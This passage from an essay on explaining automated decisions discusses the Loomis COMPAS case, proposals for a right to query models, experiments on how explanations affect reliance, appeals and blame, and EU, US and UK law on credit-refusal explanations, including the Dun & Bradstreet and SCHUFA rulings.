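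*State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about the COMPAS risk score, is also a doubtful example. Stewart codes it as a case without access and writes that the court upheld the use of COMPAS because Loomis could not verify his score. But in its judgment, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin gave a different reason, accepting that other factors supported the sentencing decision and that the score had not determined it. COMPAS had rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales, and the sentencing judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

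Loomis did lack important information. His expert witness testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin or from another state. But he had his scores, and according to a summary by the legal research site Midpage, the state argued that he also had his itemised answers and could have challenged any mistakes in them. Under Stewart's own definitions, that looks more like partial access. It is also unclear whether seeing the formula would have helped him, because the judge denied that the score had changed the sentence and nobody can check what the sentence would have been without it.

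Stewart did all the coding himself, and with so few failures, each coding decision matters. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, his decisions on access matched the earlier ones 94% of the time, which shows consistency but doesn't rule out a bias he had both times. His list of cases also contains 14 resolved cases without access, not 11, and his text describes three of those 14 as failures despite access. Another three are disputes with Uber or Lyft that failed because of arbitration clauses, which send complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. None of these corrections would remove the large gap between the groups, since even 1 success in 14 is only 7%.

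Selection is a much more serious problem. Stewart concedes that it almost certainly explains the association, and he calls his findings diagnostic, not causal. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, people may drop a case when the evidence shows no wrongdoing, and a judge may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart's coding of borderline cases adds to the problem, because he recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system and no access if their claims were general. Challengers with a better case were therefore more likely to count as having access.

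Many of the cases also have little to do with a person challenging a decision. The credit and insurance group includes the Federal Trade Commission's actions against Grubhub over hidden fees and DoNotPay over false claims about a "robot lawyer". Government agencies had access to evidence in all their resolved cases. Their success is a poor guide to what a refused applicant could achieve with the same documents.

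The study therefore cannot show how many more people would succeed if they had access. Stewart's better argument is procedural, that a case should be decided on the evidence and should not fail because the challenger could not get it.

### A right to query the model

Stewart, Huang and Grote all want people to be able to put their own questions to the model, so that the company no longer chooses the counterfactuals.

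| | Huang and Grote | Stewart |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | Limited, with no figure given | 50 for each decision |
| What people test | Their own suspicions about the decision | Standard variations chosen by a regulator, plus their own |
| What they get back | Whether the decision would change | A score, its margin of uncertainty and a percentile rank |
| Help | A case worker who knows the law, the field and the statistics | Automatic tests, plain-language reports and publicly funded testing services |
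| Result | Evidence for demanding a review | Grounds for an appeal, in which the company must justify the difference |

Under Stewart's more detailed version, which he calls counterfactual interrogation, people would request access within 30 days of the decision and test the version of the model that made it. If the company had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the person affected. People could appeal if an irrelevant change reversed the decision or moved them by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than five near the threshold. They could also appeal if three or more changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

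In Stewart's invented example, an employer's software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer then has to explain why the graduation year should matter. Some changes are harder to judge. Replacing "25 years" of experience with "extensive" also raises Maria's score above the threshold, but an employer could reasonably prefer the precise figure. Stewart leaves such disputes to whoever hears the appeal.

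Huang and Grote put more weight on human help, because people often don't know which facts about themselves are relevant. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but might not have thought to ask about the personality test. A case worker who had seen similar complaints could suggest asking about it. Stewart's automatic tests would require less skill from applicants, and he expects the tests to cover the standard protected characteristics in 10 to 15 queries. They would probably miss unusual cases such as Yaojun's.

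#### Gaming

Companies worry that applicants will use queries to learn what to claim. Huang and Grote add that well-off people are better placed to exploit this knowledge, which could increase inequality. Stewart replies that civil rights groups have tested landlords since 1968 by sending paired applicants who differ in one characteristic, without the gaming people feared. The comparison is imperfect because those testers learn whether a landlord discriminates, not how to score well. The risk is greater for inputs an applicant can easily change, such as the wording of her job description, than for those she can't, such as a genuine debt reported by a data supplier. For fraud detection, where the people asking may be the fraudsters, Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives.

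A company could also cheat by recognising test queries and answering them with a fairer model. Stewart compares this to fraud in vehicle emissions tests and suggests unannounced audits and penalties. The cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues proposed might also help, since a lender could use them to prove that it used the same model for the test query and the actual application.

#### Trade secrets and privacy

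Stewart argues that 50 queries are far too few to reconstruct a complex model. This is plausible if the model has many interactions, but a simple model can take far fewer. If a lender adds a fixed number of points for each of 50 yes/no facts, an applicant can change one fact at a time and learn every number in the formula. The two-fact rule would take only three queries. Returning just "approved" or "refused" would reveal less, but it would also hide score changes too small to reverse the decision. Lenders with simple models are therefore most at risk of having them reconstructed, and it might be easier for them to publish the rule.

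Queries can also leak information about the people in the training data. Huang and Grote note that the methods for preventing these leaks work only if the number of queries is limited, although each additional query improves an applicant's chance of finding what she needs.

#### Cost

Stewart estimates from existing complaint procedures that testing would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a system. Americans dispute about 8 million credit records a year, roughly one for every 25 people with active credit. Each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle, for a total of $40 million to $80 million a year. However, nobody has tried his scheme, and keeping old models available for testing may well cost more than checking a record. Huang and Grote, whose case workers would add to the expense, leave open how much is tolerable.

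If a lender has counted a stranger's debts as an applicant's, it can show her the file and rerun the model once with the right figure. Correcting this error doesn't require a case worker or 50 queries to the model. Queries are more useful to an applicant who suspects discrimination, because every fact in her file may be correct.

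## How explanations affect judgement and blame

A right to query the model helps only an applicant who doubts the decision, and the explanation in her refusal letter may affect whether she doubts it. An explanation may also affect the loan officer who accepts or rejects the model's recommendation. Researchers have run experiments on people in both positions.

### People who act on a model's advice

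In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see how the model worked, while others saw only its predictions. Participants were better at predicting the model's output when they could see how it worked and it had few inputs. But those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

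The newest meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combines 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between two options and researchers could check the answers. It measures effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary.

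| Comparison | Participants | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with an explanation against advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Nearly all the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would mean about one more correct decision in every 110. The true effect may be smaller, because it was only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar cases.

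An average effect close to zero could mean that people ignore explanations. It could also mean that explanations make people follow more advice, both correct and incorrect, so the gains and losses partly cancel out. To tell which, researchers have to count correct and incorrect advice separately.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system, and half of them also got written explanations. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

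People can still make more correct decisions in this way. Suppose a share p of the advice is correct, and an explanation makes people follow both correct and incorrect advice more often, by the same amount d. For a yes/no decision,

change in accuracy = p · d − (1 − p) · d = (2p − 1) · d

If 75% of the advice is correct and people follow 5 percentage points more of it, their accuracy rises by 2.5 points, even though they are no better at spotting mistakes. The same increase in following advice lowers accuracy where most of the advice is wrong. Among applicants whose files wrongly include someone else's debts, perhaps only one recommendation in five is correct, and the officers' accuracy would fall by 3 points. A lender could truthfully report that explanations had improved its officers' decisions overall, even though decisions had become worse for the applicants who most needed an officer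 to disagree with the model.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a different kind of openness, showing people the separate assessments behind an AI system's advice. The system assessed each car once from its photographs and once from its specifications, then combined the two assessments into one piece of advice. Half the participants saw the assessments as well as the advice. When the assessments agreed, seeing them made people more likely to follow the advice, although the researchers had arranged for it to be correct 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made no difference. An officer could easily make the same mistake by trusting two credit scores more because they match, since both may draw on the same false debt record.

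Explanations written by language models may have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who received such explanations relied on the AI more than people who saw only its prediction. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the used-car experiment.

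Too little reliance can also be a problem. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered difficult questions in three stages. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI's usual accuracy was about 76%, so they would probably have done much better by accepting every answer. Their confidence rose over the three stages, but the explanation did not make them more accurate.

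Participants in most of these experiments never find out whether they were right, so they have little chance to learn when to distrust the advice. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), only 10 of 74 studies of people working with AI gave participants feedback on results. Loan officers also get little feedback, since they may wait months to learn of a default and never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

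Warning people that a model may be biased might work better than explaining its reasons. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole to invented prisoners. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a graphic showing how biased the AI might be against an ethnic group. The researchers gave men and women, and black and white prisoners, the same criminal histories, so differences in the records could not account for unequal treatment.

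Participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the graphic than when they decided alone. But the recommendations were balanced between the groups, so anyone who followed them would have looked fairer. The graphic improved fairness only marginally over the same kind of recommendations without it. The bias figures were randomly generated, so the experiment shows how people react to a warning, not whether they can use an accurate one to detect a biased model.

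### Trust in a decision and the wish to appeal

An explanation may matter most to a decision subject because it affects whether she appeals. In November 2026, researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin publicised an experiment on this with 859 adults in the UK. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release on ResponseSource, describes the design but does not name the paper or a journal.

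Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, a second learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. All three groups answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Average answer (1 to 7) | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
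| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

These shifts are large for a piece of text, although the average participant still leaned towards appealing. The release does not include how much answers varied within each group, so readers cannot convert the differences into the units Haag uses.

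The two kinds of explanation lowered the intention to appeal by nearly the same amount, 0.80 points for a description of how the AI system works in general and 0.93 for an account of the recommendation itself. The general description contains no information about whether the court got the case right, so most of the effect probably didn't come from people checking the reasons and finding them sound. The researchers' analysis suggests that it came instead from feeling respected by the court, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

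This finding fits both Selbst and Barocas's view that explanations are a form of respect and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' fear that explanations make bad decisions easier to accept. A court that explains its decisions may deserve more trust for doing so, but it can treat people with respect and still decide wrongly.

Reasons seem to have a similar effect outside the courts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach found that people saw public decisions as fairer when given reasons for them. Their 4,250 participants read about decisions on refugee relocation, daycare places and university admissions.

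Imagined cases are a weak guide to real ones because a real litigant has to consider legal fees and deadlines, and may have a lawyer who can judge her chances. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of the effects on individuals whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting.

#### When fewer appeals are a good thing

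An applicant who drops a hopeless appeal saves time and money and gives the ombudsman more time for other complaints, but if she drops a good one, the mistaken decision stands. The total number of appeals does not show how many of the dropped appeals were good. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and tries three versions of its refusal letter.

| Letter | Appeals against sound refusals | Appeals against mistaken refusals | Total |
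|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| A general account of how the model works | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| A list of the debts on file | 315 | 85 | 400 |

The second and third letters both reduce appeals by a fifth, but the second leaves ten more people living with a mistake, while the third leads 35 more people to challenge one. The figures are invented, but the effect of the general account is similar to what one would expect from the Dublin experiment if people with good and bad cases react alike. The experiment does not show whether they do, because the press release reports no comparison between sound and mistaken rulings.

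Appeals also benefit people who never make one. If a data supplier matches debts to the wrong people, the first successful complaint may lead an ombudsman to check thousands of other files. Some people who lose an appeal still value having been heard. A lender has good reason to count fewer complaints as a success, so a regulator should ask how many unchallenged refusals were mistaken.

### Who gets the blame

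An applicant who suspects a mistake still has to decide who is to blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations can move blame away from the people who designed the system. Supporters of explainable AI usually hope for the opposite, that explanations will help trace a decision back to somebody.

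1. A system that gives reasons looks like something one can blame. People judge others by the reasons they act on, and tend to blame an agent more if it seems to act intentionally or seems capable of preventing the harm. An explanation can make a model look both intentional and capable.
2. The decision subject looks as if she were in control. Counterfactual explanations are supposed to show her how to get a different result, so if she gets the same result again, it may seem to be her own doing.
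3. Designers choose what the explanation contains, and can use it to emphasise the model's part or the decision subject's part over their own. This would be agency laundering with an explanation as the means.

The second part applies rather well to the applicant who was mistakenly assigned a stranger's debts. Her letter states that she would have been approved if her debt were low, which makes the refusal sound like a result of how she manages her money. The letter does not mention the data supplier that confused her with someone else.

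The officer who uses the model could also be blamed. Lima and colleagues mention that users may absorb responsibility from designers because they are closest to the harmful decision, but leave this to future work.

The evidence that people blame an AI system more when its decisions come with explanations is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. That shows people are willing to blame software, but not that explanations increase the blame. To test that, researchers have to give some people an explanation and withhold it from others.

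Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), ran an experiment with 200 people. Each participant judged whether twelve used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with a model's advice. About half also saw SHAP values for the advice. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it produce obvious errors. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the results.

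People who saw SHAP values found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and assigned it more responsibility, and both were associated with abandoning a correct judgement for wrong advice. But transparency also had a direct effect that reduced these mistakes. Explanations therefore seem to help people examine advice while making them feel less need to do so. The researchers found no comparable pattern when correct advice led people to fix their own errors.

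The experiment supports part of Lima and colleagues' argument, with reservations. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random but measured trust and responsibility without manipulating them, so someone who had followed a lot of advice might have called the AI responsible afterwards to excuse herself. Responsibility also shifted from the user to the AI. Participants were not asked to blame a designer, and none of them was a refused applicant. In lending, the most worrying part of the argument is that a counterfactual explanation could make onlookers blame the decision subject, but no published experiment appears to test this.

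### Fixing accountability by rule

One can reply that none of this should matter to an ombudsman, because the law can make the lender accountable whoever the public blames. If a statute makes the lender responsible for its model, the lender can't defend itself by sending a letter that makes the model look like an independent agent.

Lima and colleagues consider this reply but doubt that the law can ignore public opinion for long. Rules that conflict with people's sense of who is to blame may become unfamiliar "law in the books", provoke a backlash or discourage people from using beneficial systems. They note that public perceptions of risk influenced the regulation of genetically modified organisms. These concerns are a reason to explain the rule to the public, but hardly to abandon it, and they keep it themselves. They favour binding regulation, partly because designers profit from their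 systems and are often best able to compensate people.

The reply is convincing once a complaint has reached the ombudsman. Before that, perceptions matter, because an applicant who blames herself or "the computer" may never complain. A forum that can open an investigation without a complaint would depend less on whom she blames.

A rule could also counteract the loss of effort that Matschak and colleagues found. They cite a review by Lerner and Tetlock in which people who expected to be held accountable processed information more carefully and were less prone to certain biases. An officer who knows she will have to defend a refusal in her own words has a reason to check the debt record, even if the chart beside it is convincing. Participants in the car-price experiment had no such duty, so the results don't measure how much it would reduce the problem.

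### What to ask of an explanation

The experiments give little reason to expect understanding, trust, accuracy and fair assignment of blame to improve together, although supporters of explanation often expect better understanding to bring the other three. Anyone who relies on explanations for accountability should therefore test for each one separately.

- Understanding helps a lender inform the ombudsman and helps the ombudsman ask better questions. A test of whether people can predict the model's output measures it, but people who pass may still miss the model's mistakes.
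- Trust is useful to the decision subject only if it is higher when the decision is right. A careless lender gains at least as much from a reassuring letter as a careful one does, so high average trust is no evidence of accountability.
- Accuracy has to include separate figures for correct and incorrect advice. Otherwise, a lender could mistake greater obedience for better judgement.
- Blame, in the sense of who must answer, should follow from a rule that people settle beforehand. Surveys of whom people blame are still useful for finding out whether a letter discourages justified complaints.

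A regulator could test these effects on real refusals by having a lender send different letters to randomly chosen applicants. Case workers would then review a sample from each group, including people who did not appeal. The best letter would lead the largest share of wrongly refused applicants to complain without encouraging many hopeless appeals. Huang and Grote's suggestion of showing applicants the data on file would be promising to test because applicants can verify their own debts. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance on AI depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves than on whether they had an explanation.

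## Legal rights to an explanation and the methods used to meet them

In the European Union, a lender may be legally required to explain a refusal to the applicant, mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The regulation doesn't specify a method for producing this information, so companies and courts have had to work out what information is sufficient.

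### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case began in Austria when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a bad risk. The data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It still gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already told her enough.

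CK knew that the company had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. She also had a score from the company showing very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

She challenged the city's decision, and the Vienna court that heard the case appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert's list was long:

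- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data would have received the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after CK had won her order, the Court held that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The judges inferred this mainly from the purpose of the right, which is to help people use their rights under Article 22 of the GDPR to give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. They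 can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

The judges did not adopt the expert's list. They held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. They also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

They suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed with the GDPR in mind. But the suggestion leaves open how many variations a company must report and who chooses them, so a company might still pick the harmless ones.

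The words "actually applied" may be the hardest part of the judgment to comply with. If the score CK received differed from the one used to refuse her, the company has to explain how it calculated the score used in the refusal. The wording could also make Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations a legal one, because the simple formula that LIME fits does not contain the principles the company applied. The judges did not consider any particular explanation method.

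The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must get enough information to verify the explanation herself. The Court of Justice pointed her to the separate right to see her personal data, which lets her check that the data are correct. It did not give her a way to check that the company's description matches its model.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court. That body weighs the competing interests and decides whether the person may see all of it, part of it, or only a basic explanation. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule. In Bovens's terms, the authority or court is the forum, and it can inspect the company's conduct even when the person affected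 cannot, though it still needs someone who can understand a scoring formula.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Credit bureaus could once use this wording to avoid the article by arguing that they only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The bank could not explain the score because it had never seen the calculation.

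The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv, 2026) considers that the ruling clearly strengthened consumers' rights.

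But an applicant cannot easily show how heavily a bank relied on a score. The German Federal Court of Justice dealt with this problem on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In 2023, the claimant had received a letter listing all the scores SCHUFA had sent to its customers about him in the previous twelve months. For each score, the letter gave ratings for groups of data such as past payment problems, recent credit activity and length of credit history. The estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across requests from the same bank, and the letter did not explain why.

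SCHUFA formally won the appeals, and the Higher Regional Court of Dresden has to hear all four cases again (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). The Federal Court of Justice's reasons were much less favourable to the company. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm, and named six regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

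The new rule on proof works in three steps.

1. The claimant shows that SCHUFA sent a score about him to a company.
2. He shows that this company, or one connected to it, made a decision against him at around the same time.
3. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that.

SCHUFA can't do so merely by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess credit themselves. According to Pfitzer, the reasoning is that this duty doesn't show how much banks rely on the score in practice.

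If the score was decisive, the 2023 letter was inadequate. In it, SCHUFA had marked each group of data on a scale from "++" to "–", which is a rough kind of feature attribution. The judges want to know how SCHUFA arrives at these marks and weighs the groups against each other. SCHUFA also has to explain obvious discrepancies, such as very different scores for the same person. This is the closest the European rulings come to judging an explanation made up only of feature attributions.

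Under the German ruling, the right to an explanation has two important limits. First, it does not cover scores that nobody used. SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", which it says it provides only to the consumer. If that is true, the consumer has no right to an explanation of it. Second, the GDPR does not oblige SCHUFA to explain how scientifically sound its scores are. A claimant can therefore learn how the company calculated his score without learning whether such scores predict anything, although Huang and Grote would require a model's track record as part of the justification for using it.

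The letters also describe a model that SCHUFA has since replaced. In *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, Huertas dates the change to 17 March 2026 and notes that the company holds data on more than 68 million people. The new score adds up points for twelve criteria, which makes it much more like an interpretable model. In a commentary, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated because of the new score, since she thinks they set a dangerous course. Her title describes the first limit well, because somebody who wants to understand her score before she applies for a loan may have to wait until a bank refuses her.

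### Three European provisions

An applicant refused credit may now be able to rely on three EU provisions. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk and lists credit scoring as high-risk. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 governs loans to consumers, and EU countries have had to apply national rules based on it since 20 November 2026.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
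|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with similar effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
| Who must explain | Whoever controls the data processing, which can be a credit bureau | The organisation using the system | The lender |
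| Content | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effect on the decision |
| Other rights | Human intervention, giving one's view and contesting the decision, in most permitted cases | None in the article itself | Human intervention, giving one's view and a review by the lender |

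The triggers make a large practical difference. Suppose a loan officer considers the applicant's score of 50 and bank statements, then refuses the loan. If the officer really made the decision herself, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not apply. The Consumer Credit Directive still does, because the assessment involved automated processing. A lender that buys its scores will then need enough information from the supplier to explain them, so it has a reason to negotiate for disclosure.

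The content also differs, because Article 86 concerns the decision as a whole and the part the AI system played in it. An account of the model alone could explain why it scored the applicant so low but leave out that an officer had the power to overrule it, and a description of the procedure alone could do the reverse.

These rights may entitle an applicant to only one explanation. Article 86 applies only "to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski concludes that it gives way to the Consumer Credit Directive for credit scoring. That seems right for most of an ordinary refusal letter. But under that wording, Article 86 could still apply in part, for example if a national credit law entitled the applicant to the logic of the score but not to an account of how the loan officer used it.

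It is also uncertain when Article 86 will have much practical effect. As adopted, the AI Act was due to apply to high-risk systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so postponing the classification rule would leave it with little to apply to.

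The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in the same month. The present text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The proposed text would instead say that organisations may make such decisions in those three situations. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The change would make automated lending easier, but people would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so the purpose on which the Court of Justice based the right to an explanation would remain.

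### Refusal notices in the United States and Britain

American law is narrower than the European provisions but more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Stating that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so American lenders avoid the dispute about what counts as "solely automated".

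The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. Both methods are feature attributions, with different baselines, and American regulators accepted them long before SHAP existed. Under either method, the lender that considers only income and debt would report the applicant's debt, because she received the maximum points for income.

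A lender need not explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It might give only "excessive obligations in relation to income" as the reason, without stating what level of debt would have been acceptable. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, took the position that the complexity of an algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons.

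A second American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may be more useful to the applicant whose record includes somebody else's debts. If the lender relied on a credit report to refuse her, it must name the bureau that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. She can then use the stated reason for the refusal to decide which part of the report to check for the mistake.

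Britain diverged from the EU when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, with effect from February 2026. Companies may now rely on most lawful grounds to make solely automated decisions with significant effects, instead of needing one of the three exceptions. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

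In return, the company must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so it would still count if a clerk approved every recommendation without reading it. The Vienna ruling does not bind British courts, although they may take it into account. A refused applicant in Britain therefore has a right to information, but exactly what the company must disclose is less settled than in the EU.

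### Scoring methods against the AI Act

None of these laws requires SHAP, LIME or any other method by name, and researchers have started to examine which methods would satisfy them. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods for suitability under several articles of the AI Act, including Article 86.

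They first translated each article into properties that an explanation should have. For Article 86, an explanation should be faithful, meaning that it includes the factors that influenced the output and no others. It should be robust, so that small irrelevant changes or deliberate manipulation do not alter it. It should also be sparse, with few factors. They then rated each method from 1 to 5 on every property. A method's final score is

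S = (faithfulness + robustness + sparsity) / 3

with each part converted to a scale that ends at 1. Within robustness, stability counts fully and resistance to manipulation counts half, because the researchers consider it only partly required. DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, got 1 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness is therefore (1 + 0.5 · 4) / 1.5 = 2 out of 5, or 0.40. The published ratings give these results for five of the methods.

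| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Sparsity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules derived with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues list SHAP, anchors and RuleSHAP as the three best methods, but by their own formula DiCE ties with RuleSHAP. DiCE loses most of its points on stability because it starts its search at a random point and can return a different counterfactual each time. A lender could prevent this by searching in a fixed order. With a stability rating of 5, DiCE would score 0.84, higher than SHAP.

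The researchers tested the sensitivity of their ranking only by changing the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order stayed the same. They did not vary the ratings, which are much more uncertain. ChatGPT produced the first version of the ratings, and the researchers revised every one after consulting the literature. They warn that the results are only meaningful as a comparison among these ten methods and do not prove compliance.

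SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is the hardest to accept, because the refused applicant got the same SHAP values from two lenders with very different rules. Sovrano and colleagues recommend using SHAP as the main evidence and counterfactuals to present it to people who need something simple. The Court of Justice's suggestion in CK's case is a reason to give counterfactuals a larger role.

Legal experts were not satisfied with either SHAP values or contrastive explanations when State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed them several explanations of a bank's automated credit decision. Contrastive explanations compare the applicant with similar people who got a different result. The researchers collected nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six of the experts about whether the explanations would comply with the GDPR.

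The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought that important information was missing. The researchers could not identify any method that complied by itself. The experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation helped people exercise their rights, which is also how the Court of Justice reasoned. The study used only nine hand-picked experts, so it can't show what lawyers in general think, let alone what a judge would decide. But ordinary borrowers are unlikely to find these explanations easy if specialists in law and AI struggled with them.

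State and colleagues also cite guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that a lender should explain to people both the calculation and why it considers the data relevant. No explanation method can compute the lender's reasons, so someone at the lender would have to write them.

### Two replies to the refused applicant

The two-fact lender is simple enough to show what difference this makes. Its first possible reply contains only the SHAP values for her score.

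> We assessed your application automatically and have refused it. The average score is 52.5. Your high income added 13.75 points and your high debt subtracted 16.25, giving you a score of 50.

The second aims to meet the Court of Justice's test. The sums of money are invented.

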